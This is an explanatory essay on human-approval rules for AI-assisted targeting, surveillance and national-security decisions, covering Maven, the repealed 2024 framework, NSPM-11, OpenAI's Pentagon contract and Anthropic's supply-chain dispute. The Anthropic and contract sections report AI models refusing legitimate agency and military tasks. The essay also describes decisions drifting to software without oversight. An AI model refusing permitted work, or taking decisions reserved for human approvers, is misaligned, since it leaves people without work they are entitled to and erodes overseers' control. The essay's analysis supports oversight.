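# Decisions that need a named person's approval before AI-assisted action: targeting, rules of engagement, surveillance, arrest and evidence

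## What it means to require a named person's approval

An approval requirement is a rule that an action may not go ahead until a specified person has agreed to it. Armed forces, intelligence agencies, police forces and courts apply such rules to decisions that can kill people, lock them up or expose their private lives to the state. For example, a judge signs a search warrant and a commander approves an air strike. The rules are much older than artificial intelligence, but software now does some of the work that comes before approval, such as picking out possible targets in drone video, matching faces against police databases and drafting reports. The person who approves often sees a finished recommendation and little of what went into it. Software that finds, ranks or recommends options and leaves the decision to a person is usually called a decision-support system.

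### From recommendation to signature

*Targeting* (2018), a set of teaching slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (ISMLLW), contains the kind of card on which an officer might approve a strike. The target is a headquarters, the weapon is a Mk-82 bomb, and the stated aim is to weaken a force that attacks civilians in Tripoli. The collateral damage estimate is level 5, the level at which planners estimate casualties, and beside it are two figures, D:250 and N:12. These look like expected casualties by day and by night, since the card ends with "Night time attack only".

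Suppose software had proposed this headquarters as a target. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how that would work on the US military's main targeting platform. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. A user selects one, compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike, all on the same screen. Other people have already done earlier steps, which Defense One (2026) takes from the journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options, an intelligence staff builds a database of thousands of possible targets along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools, and a "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions. At some point between the software marking a target and the strike, a particular officer has to approve it. Five things determine who that officer is and how meaningful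 the approval is.

The *decision category* is the class of decisions the rule applies to, such as strikes expected to kill civilians. The decision to strike the headquarters on the card falls into this category even at night.

The *trigger* is the event that makes the rule apply. It might be the target nomination (the formal proposal to put the headquarters on the target list), the completed casualty estimate, or the order to release the bomb. An officer who approves at nomination may be relying on facts that will be weeks old when the aircraft arrives. At release the information is current, but the officer must decide while a crew waits. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American manual on joint targeting, something is already a target when staff are only considering it for possible action, so the word "target" doesn't show which stage a case has reached.

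The *approver* is the person who must agree before the action goes ahead. The *record* shows afterwards who agreed, when, on what information, and with what conditions, such as acting only at night. A useful record also includes refusals, because without them nobody can tell whether an approver weighs each case or approves everything.

The last is the *emergency route*, which lets people act first and obtain approval within a fixed time afterwards. It suits surveillance fairly well, because an agency can stop listening and destroy what it gathered if approval is refused, but it suits bombing badly, because a strike can't be undone. Armed forces short of time therefore tend to use delegation, which passes the power to approve to a lower-ranking person, or advance authority, which is approval given beforehand for any action that meets stated conditions. Military Times' *New rules allow more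 civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported that the Pentagon had delegated approval of riskier strikes from US Central Command to the general running the war, because fleeting targets could escape during the wait for approval.

### A name, a post or "a human"

Some rules name an individual as the approver, and that person's power to approve ends when he or she leaves the job. Others name a post, as in the Military Times example, where the power went to whoever commanded the war, at the time Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland. Naming a post works as well as naming a person if only one person holds the post at a time and the log shows who was on duty.

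Public assurances about AI often don't specify who must approve a decision. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target in Iran. That would be true whether a general or the most junior operator in the room decided. The range of possible approvers is wide. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that with parts of the software behind Maven, an operator can approve a target and the system then automatically connects sensor to weapon. It also reports that in trials a soldier on the ground approved targeting information over a phone or tablet link. American forces may have stricter internal rules, but the assurance that "a human decides"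 gives an outsider no way to find out which human decided or to hold that person responsible.

### In the loop and on the loop

Most discussion of these arrangements distinguishes a *human in the loop*, who must act before anything happens, from a *human on the loop*, who can stop a system that otherwise acts by itself. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* gives an example of each from air defence. A Patriot missile battery can select a target by itself but fires only after someone presses "Confirm". A Phalanx gun, once switched on, selects and engages targets by itself unless its crew press "Abort". If the crew fail to react, the Patriot does not fire but the Phalanx does. Only the Patriot's button enforces approval of each shot. The Phalanx crew can veto a shot, but any approval came earlier, from the person who decided to switch the gun on.

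The phrases are less precise than they sound. *Principles into Practice*, from the King's Centre for Military Ethics, notes that "in the loop" appears in neither British nor American formal doctrine, and defines it more strictly, as a person authorising every stage. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the vocabulary altogether. He points out that the label depends on where one draws the loop. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on it if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Conflicting descriptions of the C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, support his point. The Strategist groups it with Phalanx, as a weapon that people can only stop. DiNapoli describes an operator who certifies each target, in a window so short that some critics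 consider the operator out of the loop.

DiNapoli's other, more damaging objection is that neither phrase sets any standard for the person's contribution, so somebody who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is in the loop as fully as somebody who studies the evidence. He would replace both phrases with "meaningful human control", which he takes to exist when a person can understand and shape what the system does. That is a better aim for policy as a whole, and it gives weight to control exercised during design and testing, but it is too broad for a crew to use in determining whether they may fire. "In the loop" is still useful for one narrow purpose, specifying what happens when nobody answers.

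### Where to draw the category

Categories come in roughly three kinds, and each leaves something out.

One kind of approval requirement depends on how much harm an action is likely to cause. The Pentagon's law of war manual, in a passage quoted by The Cipher Brief, describes procedures for referring proposed attacks with higher risks of incidental harm to more senior commanders. For some years American forces used a numerical threshold, the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. As Defense Daily explains, a commander whose strike was likely to kill more non-combatants than the cutoff had to seek approval from the head of the air operations centre, the combatant commander, the defence secretary or even the president. The Pentagon removed the threshold from its doctrine in 2018.

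A consequence category depends on forecasts. If software fails to notice a family in a building, the estimate falls and a junior officer keeps the case, so the error that makes the strike worse also removes the senior review. Outcomes can also differ from forecasts. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a coalition strike at Hatra, in Iraq, that broke a limit written as "NCV = 0". A per-strike threshold also doesn't account for totals, so a hundred strikes that each fall just below it may never reach a senior officer.

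A category can instead be defined by legal power, such as a judge's exclusive power to issue warrants. This definition is clear and leaves little room for estimation, but it covers only the act that the law reserves. If the police already hold the data, a program might rank thousands of people by suspicion before any officer applies for a warrant against one of them, and the judge would see only that person's case.

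The remaining kind of requirement is defined by function, such as any launch of a weapon. It is easy to apply, but it takes effect late in the process. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, excludes systems that are not weapons. DiNapoli describes three programs from a 2020 demonstration. One compiled sensor data, the next turned it into target coordinates, and the last paired targets with weapons. Michael Meier, an Army legal adviser, observed that none of the three was a weapon system, so the directive did not apply to them. Broader wording can cover earlier steps. A 2024 White House framework protected the human role in actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons, and "informing" covers a good deal of staff work.

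The steps before approval determine which options reach the approver. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes software that improves a commander's view of the battlefield from software that suggests courses of action and thereby changes the commander's choices. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that reorders priorities across several levels of command as a battle develops. The power to decide passes to the system without anyone having chosen to hand it over. An officer at the end of such a chain can refuse a bad proposal but cannot choose an option that the software ranked too low for him to see.

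### Six tests of an approver

Even when a rule specifies exactly who must approve an action, that person may be unable to do the job well. Their adequacy depends on their authority, competence, information and time, their independence from whoever proposed the action, and whether they are answerable for the decision afterwards.

Authority means the power to approve an action, or to refuse it and have the refusal upheld. An officer whose superiors routinely override his refusals lacks this authority, as does one who approves a strike above his own limit. Competence covers the law, the weapon and the software. Richard and colleagues draw on research on supervising automated systems to argue that a supervisor needs to understand the system's current state, what it is likely to do next and where it stops performing well.

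DiNapoli cites a sensible standard from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, that the person approving should have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. The officer with the Tripoli card would want to see the imagery, its date and the basis for the figure of 12. With the card alone, he can check only whether it is internally consistent. None of this helps unless he has time to use it. Richard and colleagues report that, in studies of people who supervise several machines remotely, the time available to intervene is one of the strongest predictors of how well they take over, and often a better one than experience.

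The approver's independence gets less attention. DiNapoli tabulates four proposed definitions of meaningful human control, and none requires the approver to be separate from the proposer. Warrants depend on that separation. A police officer applies, and a judge with no stake in the investigation decides. Military commanders often approve strikes that serve their own plans, so the nearest substitute for a judge is a legal adviser or a higher headquarters. Software adds a difficulty, because checking a recommendation against the same data feed that produced it provides little independent verification. Software can also remove unwritten checks. Human planners catch one another's mistakes while coordinating, and Richard and colleagues note that this verification disappears when an AI agent takes over the coordination.

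Answerability has the firmest international backing. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that people must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapon systems because accountability cannot pass to machines. The danger is that the person closest to the event gets the blame. DiNapoli's example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017 after its crew lost track of which station had the steering. Ten sailors died, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely, but reporters could find no consequences for anyone who developed or deployed the controls. It is fair to hold an approver responsible for a decision only to the extent that the other five tests were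 met.

### Seconds and errors

Simple arithmetic shows whether an approver has a chance. If each decision goes to one approver and nobody takes a break, then

review time in seconds = 3,600 × approvers ÷ decisions per hour.

In a hypothetical targeting cell, six approvers must review 240 nominations an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each (3,600 × 6 ÷ 240). To give each nomination ten minutes, the cell would need 40 approvers. If better software doubles the nominations with the same staff, review time drops to 45 seconds. Richard and colleagues describe this mechanism in another of their scenarios, where the system's rate of production, not the staff's capacity, determines how many items each officer must monitor.

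The main reason to doubt that people will reliably spot bad recommendations in a short review is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term slightly more broadly, for over-reliance on automated systems, and divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction, as when an approver accepts a building as a target because the software has wrongly labelled it a barracks. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when the approver overlooks a school next door that the software never flagged. The bias can occur without advanced software. The paper cites the British Post Office, where people trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial contrary evidence and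 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted.

How much gets through depends on the share of errors that approvers miss, a quantity only experiments can supply:

wrong approvals = decisions × error rate × share of errors missed.

If 10% of the invented cell's nominations are wrong and its approvers miss half of those, they approve 240 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 12 wrong nominations every hour. If they also approve every sound nomination, one in 19 approvals is wrong. The formula treats the missed share as fixed, but people with 45 seconds to decide will probably miss more than people with 90, so it is likely to understate the errors in a busy cell.

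If a second signature were required, and the second officer caught half of the errors the first had approved, errors would fall from 12 to 6 an hour. With the same six people, however, the extra reviews would cut the time for each to about 46 seconds, and an officer who sees a colleague's signature on the card may not look as hard.

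## United States rules on which national-security decisions AI may not take: the 2024 list, its repeal and company contracts

In October 2024 the Biden administration published a list of things that American military and intelligence agencies could not use AI to do. President Trump withdrew it nineteen months later. Since then, the rules about which national-security decisions still need a human have been spread across an act of Congress on nuclear policy, the internal rules of separate departments, and the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, parts of which are not public.

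### The list of October 2024

The list was part of the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), published alongside National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's general instruction on AI in defence and intelligence. The framework applied to AI inside "national security systems", roughly the computer systems that agencies use for intelligence, military command and classified work. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the framework regulated three groups of uses: those it prohibited, those it called "high-impact", and those that affect federal employees, such as hiring and promotion.

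The framework prohibited nine uses. Five were purposes that no official could approve. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer, to unlawfully discriminate, to infer someone's religion, race or politics from biometric data alone, or, with narrow exceptions, to detect a person's emotions.

The other four prohibitions protected a person's part in a decision to very different degrees. AI could not make the final decision on anyone's immigration status, including asylum. An official had to make it, but the framework didn't specify which one. Intelligence reports based solely on AI output had to carry a warning saying so, but the rule didn't require anyone's approval. AI could estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with "oversight by trained personnel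 who are responsible for such estimations". The last prohibition concerned nuclear weapons.

The casualty clause addressed the risk that software would underestimate the harm from a strike, so that the case never reached senior officers. The framework put a trained person in charge of the estimate before it was used to determine who approves the strike. It left the approval itself to other rules.

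All nine prohibitions applied only to using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do the forbidden thing. That wording works well for discrimination, where purpose matters, but badly for decisions that pass to software gradually. An agency might automate one step after another to save time, until the official in charge approved everything on the screen. It could then truthfully deny that it had ever intended to remove the official from the decision.

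The framework allowed high-impact uses of AI, with safeguards. It defined these as uses where the AI's output serves as "a principal basis for a decision or action" that could create or worsen significant risks to, for example, national security, civil liberties or safety. It also counted some activities as high-impact by default if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. These included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and handling chemical, biological or nuclear materials that someone might accidentally make usable as weapons. AI could influence a decision on someone's immigration status, with safeguards, but could not make it. The framework did not cover autonomous weapons, which remained under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

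Each agency decided for itself whether a use met the definition, and "principal basis" leaves room for argument. If an analyst puts a name on a watchlist after reading an AI-generated risk score, two intercepted messages and a travel record, the agency could reasonably claim that the score was only one input among four, even if she would never have opened the file without it. The default list helped because "significantly influences" is easier to satisfy than "principal basis".

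### Safeguards and waivers

Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start applying the safeguards to high-impact uses. The White House framework required a written assessment of benefits and risks, a test in realistic conditions, and, where practicable, an evaluation by someone who had not helped develop the system. Operators needed training on the particular product and how it fails, and agencies had to reduce over-reliance on AI, such as automation bias. Agencies also had to establish "clear human accountability" for decisions based on AI and a way to refer difficult cases to senior leaders.

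Of the six tests of an approver, these safeguards were strongest on competence and answerability. They also provided some independence, but only for the system's evaluator, who might look at it once before deployment, not for anyone who reviewed individual decisions. The framework set no minimum review time, so an agency could have followed every safeguard and still given each operator only 45 seconds per case.

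By contrast, only an agency's Chief AI Officer could waive safeguards, after consulting officials such as the civil liberties officer, and could not delegate that power. A waiver covered one application for up to a year and could be renewed by the officer. The officer had to find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The head of the department and the president's national security adviser had to be notified within three days. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers each year. This was a well-designed approval requirement, with a named approver, a written record and an expiry date, but it did not extend to the nine prohibitions.

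Under the framework, Chief AI Officers decided whether a safeguard had become an unacceptable impediment, but they also had to advocate the benefits of AI and remove barriers to its responsible use. This was the weak point of the approval process, because someone whose job includes speeding up adoption is not the most independent judge of safeguards.

### What replaced it

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". NSPM-11 doesn't name the framework, but Biden's officials wrote the framework to carry out a section of Memorandum-25, so "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it.

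NSPM-11 contains no comparable list. It forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and it requires systems to be reliable and controllable. Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for "these obligations". *Small Wars Journal (2026)* summarises this as personal accountability at every level of command, which might suggest a broader scope than the text has. The obligations in that paragraph of NSPM-11 concern speech, bias, surveillance and privacy, and it doesn't identify any decision, such as a strike or an arrest, that a commander must take in person.

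Two documents were supposed to fill the gap by 3 September 2026, 90 days after the signing: a classified annex, and a governance policy for AI in national security systems from the White House budget office and the committee that sets security rules for those systems. There is no sign that either has been published, although the annex could exist in secret. Under the memorandum, the policy should be consistent, where appropriate, with the budget office's rules for civilian agencies. Those rules also require risk management for high-impact AI and a Chief AI Officer in each agency, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws. Something like the 2024 safeguards may therefore return.

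Departments are keeping their own rules for now, because under NSPM-11 they are to revise those rules only after the new guidance arrives. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security still prohibits relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or refusals of government benefits. The department's directive covers its intelligence staff and national security systems. However, a revision now lets its Chief AI Officer waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses", after coordinating with other officials and documenting the reasons. The officer can't waive law, regulation or government-wide policy. Under the 2024 framework, that policy included nine prohibitions that no Chief AI Officer could lift, but the framework is gone, so government-wide policy now restricts the officer less.

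### Was the repeal justified?

The administration's case is about speed. In NSPM-11 Trump blames his predecessors for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", while rivals deployed AI with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites "surging demand" for AI among the agencies. The argument is plausible for the high-impact safeguards, because AI companies release new models every few months and an agency that had to assess, test and independently evaluate each one for each use might always be a version or two behind. NSPM-11 aims to close this gap between the models the public can use and those available to national-security staff.

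Still, the memorandum gives no example of a system that the 2024 rules delayed, and those rules already allowed waivers for safeguards that impeded critical operations. Breaking Defense (2024) judged at the time that the rules aimed to regulate sensitive uses of AI, not ban them, without obstructing the race with China. The argument from speed is even weaker for the nine prohibitions, because most of them required no paperwork, and letting an agency remove humans from nuclear decisions does not help it buy software faster.

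Critics and supporters disagree about how much has changed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomes the updated military policies and the plans to recruit technical staff. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, goes further, reading the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution by an administration that had given AI companies a fairly free hand.

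Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, sees "more continuity than change". In Nguyen and Horowitz (2026), *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he argues that experts from both parties have long wanted a human chain of command to answer for AI, as the memorandum requires. He questions whether this White House will implement it, since accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

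Horowitz is right about the principle, but accountability and approval serve different purposes. A commander who must answer for a decision afterwards has a reason to be careful, while a decision category lets a junior officer know beforehand when to stop and ask. Without one, officers have to work out for themselves which decisions are too serious for software, and they may not agree. The Associated Press reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, could imagine a future in which AI determines what to hit, provided people were confident that it would use violence only where they intended. Other commanders might reserve the choice of target for a person. The public text of NSPM-11 would allow either approach.

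### Nuclear launch

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no law requires anyone else to agree. The 2024 framework barred agencies from using AI to remove people from any step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

"Informing" was the more ambitious half of the clause. A president who hears that missiles are on their way may have only minutes to decide, and knows little beyond what the warning centre and his military advisers tell him. If software classified the radar tracks, judged the attack real and drew up the options, he would still decide, but his choice would depend on an assessment that no person had checked. He would fully meet the test of authority but barely meet the tests of information and time. The clause kept people in those earlier steps, though it prohibited only their deliberate removal.

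In late 2024, Congress declared in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 that it is US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. On 16 November that year, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

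Section 1638 survives the repeal because a president can't rescind an act of Congress, but it binds only loosely. It is a statement of policy about what "should not" happen, with no penalty or procedure. It is also narrower than the framework. It covers weapons and the validation and execution of orders, but doesn't clearly cover the analysis that reaches the president before he decides. The Biden–Xi statement is a political commitment between two leaders, one of whom has left office, rather than a treaty, and it too concerns the decision itself. The public text of NSPM-11 does not contain the word "nuclear". Unless the classified annex or an internal military order covers the point, there is no longer an explicit rule that people must stay involved in informing the president.

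### A contract that borrows its limits

Companies can also restrict what an agency does with their models. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out part of a contract for using its models on classified networks ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). OpenAI announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. In the contract, the third is a promise that the system will not assume "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities".

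Those authorities appear earlier in the same sentence. They are law, regulation and Department policy. So the clause doesn't itself reserve any decision for a human. It picks up whatever other rules reserve:

decisions closed to the system = high-stakes decisions ∩ decisions that law, regulation or Department policy reserves for a human.

Suppose that ten kinds of high-stakes decision currently need a human's approval, two because of statutes and eight because of Pentagon policy. The contract bars the system from taking any of them. If the defence secretary then withdraws five of the policies, the contract covers only five kinds of decision, although nobody has amended it and OpenAI may not have heard about the change. Congress would have to pass a law to remove either of the statutory requirements, but the secretary can remove the others with a signature. The clause is therefore weakest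 for approval rules set by internal policy, which are most of the military's approval rules.

The rest of the contract doesn't compensate for this, because its general rule allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Once a decision no longer needs human approval, that rule lets the system take it.

OpenAI anticipated the objection and maintains that the contract refers to the surveillance and autonomous weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. One sentence cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests a fixed version, but that sentence is about testing. The phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date, so by contrast it seems to include later changes to the rules, although an unpublished part of the contract might provide otherwise.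 OpenAI's assurance also mentions only surveillance and autonomous weapons, not the high-stakes decisions that the third red line is meant to cover.

Even a frozen version would be limited, because it would preserve the approval rules of February 2026, good or bad, and omit any category that seemed unnecessary at the time. It also would not regulate the quality of approval. The system must not "assume" a decision, but it may presumably recommend one, so the department would still comply with the clause if an officer accepted 200 recommendations an hour.

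OpenAI drafted one part of the contract differently. On 2 March 2026, after a few days of further talks, it announced an addition under which the department understands the contract to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The addition begins by invoking applicable laws but then describes the forbidden conduct directly, so that description would remain even if Congress or the Pentagon relaxed the rules on buying data. A similar sentence on approvals might have listed the decisions that the system may never take, such as ordering a strike or putting a person on a target list.

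Besides the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on other safeguards. It offers the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters, and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. It can also end the contract if the department breaks the terms. These safeguards could work where a clause fails, since a filter can block a request as soon as somebody makes it. However, NSPM-11, which came later, requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend. A filter that refuses a military request could fit that description. NSPM-11 also requires agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year.

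### Which version did OpenAI sign?

The public knows the contract mainly from passages that OpenAI chose to publish. Another part became public in September 2026 through a freedom of information lawsuit. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version labelled P00003, which expanded a 2025 prototype deal worth up to $200 million. P00003 defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day.

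OpenAI denies ever agreeing to those words. Its spokesman said the document looked like an earlier draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and the Pentagon had removed it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released document was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to provide the right one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

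The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. But officials sometimes release the wrong file, and both parties to the contract now give the same account. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The signed version would settle the matter, but neither party had produced it when the article appeared. The later update of 27 February, which allowed use on classified networks, has a section with the same heading as the disputed one, but the government blacked out all the text under it.

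A low refusal rate need not remove any human from a decision, because a model that refuses a request is not an approver. Ordinary chatbots refuse many legitimate military tasks, such as helping to prioritise air strikes. But refusals are one of the safeguards OpenAI offers in place of firmer wording, so it matters whether the customer asked for as few of them as possible. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards. She also objected to the whole arrangement because it lets private companies settle questions of warfare that are the state's responsibility.

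### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wanted limits that did not depend on the law. The Pentagon, which was already using Claude in its Maven targeting platform, insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused two of these, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The formal decision followed four days later, on 3 March 2026, and excluded Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain, including the work of its contractors.

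Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports both rulings. In August a federal court in California struck down the designation under section 3252 of Title 10, a military procurement law, finding that the government had exceeded the statute and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

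The two courts disagreed less than the results suggest. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court held that the 2018 act requires only a reasonable finding of risk, not a bad motive. It did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. The dissenting judge thought that both statutes require malice.

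The evidence of risk consisted largely of refusals. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the judges found this fear reasonable. They also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use.

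A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that an officer with lawful authority to act should not discover during an operation that a supplier disagrees, and that the supplier's staff answer to no voter or commander. But this mainly supports agreeing the limits before signing, or buying a different model. It doesn't explain why contractors also had to remove Anthropic's products from their work. Seventeen former officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, told the court that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found the reasons later. They added that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation.

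The exclusion under the 2018 act stands for now, but Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

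If it survives, companies will have a strong reason to prefer limits like OpenAI's, which follow the law, over limits like Anthropic's, which go beyond it. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency who writes alongside Horowitz, says it is unresolved whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits. He favors Congress. That would answer Khlaaf's objection to private companies making the rules. It would also strengthen clauses like OpenAI's, because a decision that a statute reserves for a human stays reserved until Congress changes the statute.

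### AI-written code

The Pentagon still requires human approval for some decisions, at least for software. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, requires "human review and approval for AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functionality". It covers software throughout the department, including national security systems, but exempts research and prototype work until the software goes into acquisition or operational use. The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" that must go through the same or similar review and security tests as human-written code.

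The trigger is clear and comes before the change becomes part of a working system. A programmer can usually test a change, reject it and try again with little harm, which is not true of a strike. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, notes that developers "remain fully accountable" for code that they generate with AI, so staff could be held responsible if things go badly.

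The instruction calls for a human approver but doesn't specify a post, a rank or any independence from the person who prompted the AI, so a developer might be able to approve their own change unless the ordinary code-review rules prevent it. Teams must record which models and datasets they used, but the AI rules don't require them to name the person who approved the result. The glossary doesn't define "safety-critical". Units apply for exceptions through an online portal, and the instruction leaves it to the portal's guidance to set out the grounds for an exception and who decides.

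In targeting software, the rule would probably apply if an AI tool rewrote the code that checks coordinates against a no-strike list, but probably not if engineers retrained the vision model that marks possible targets. Retraining can change which buildings the model marks without adding any AI-generated code. The instruction requires performance benchmarks for retraining but does not require a particular person to approve it.

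## Approval of autonomous weapons before they are built and fielded

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins and again before forces use it in operations, unless an exemption applies. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the directive in November 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023. Once officials have approved a type of weapon, the directive doesn't require anyone to approve each attack.

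The directive does not ban any autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop when forces use them in battle, according to a War on the Rocks article by someone who worked on the 2023 revision. The article lists both ideas among the persistent myths about the directive.

### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find candidates, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile. A specific group must be a particular set, such as one formation of enemy tanks, so a weapon that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

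Semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review, provided that they have no mode in which they are meant to select targets themselves. Some autonomous weapons skip it too. If an operator can intervene and stop the weapon, forces may use it without senior review to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, or to defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. It must select objects as targets, not people. The other exemption is for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming. In simple cases the rules give these results:

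| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank a pilot has chosen | No | A person selected the target |
| Supervised gun that shoots down rockets over a base | No | Local defence against objects |
| The same gun, set to fire at people near the fence | Yes | The exemption covers objects only |
| Jammer that picks enemy radars by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
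| Drone that searches a valley for any rocket launcher and attacks it | Yes | Software selects the target, and no exemption covers such an attack |

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted supervised weapons from senior review only when they defended crewed platforms and installations. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was added later, and it matters more as drones multiply. It excludes people as targets, but a crewed boat still counts as an object. An uncrewed patrol vessel whose weapon had never gone through senior review could therefore sink a crewed boat that its software had classified as an attacker, while an operator watched with the power to stop it.

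The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that several other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

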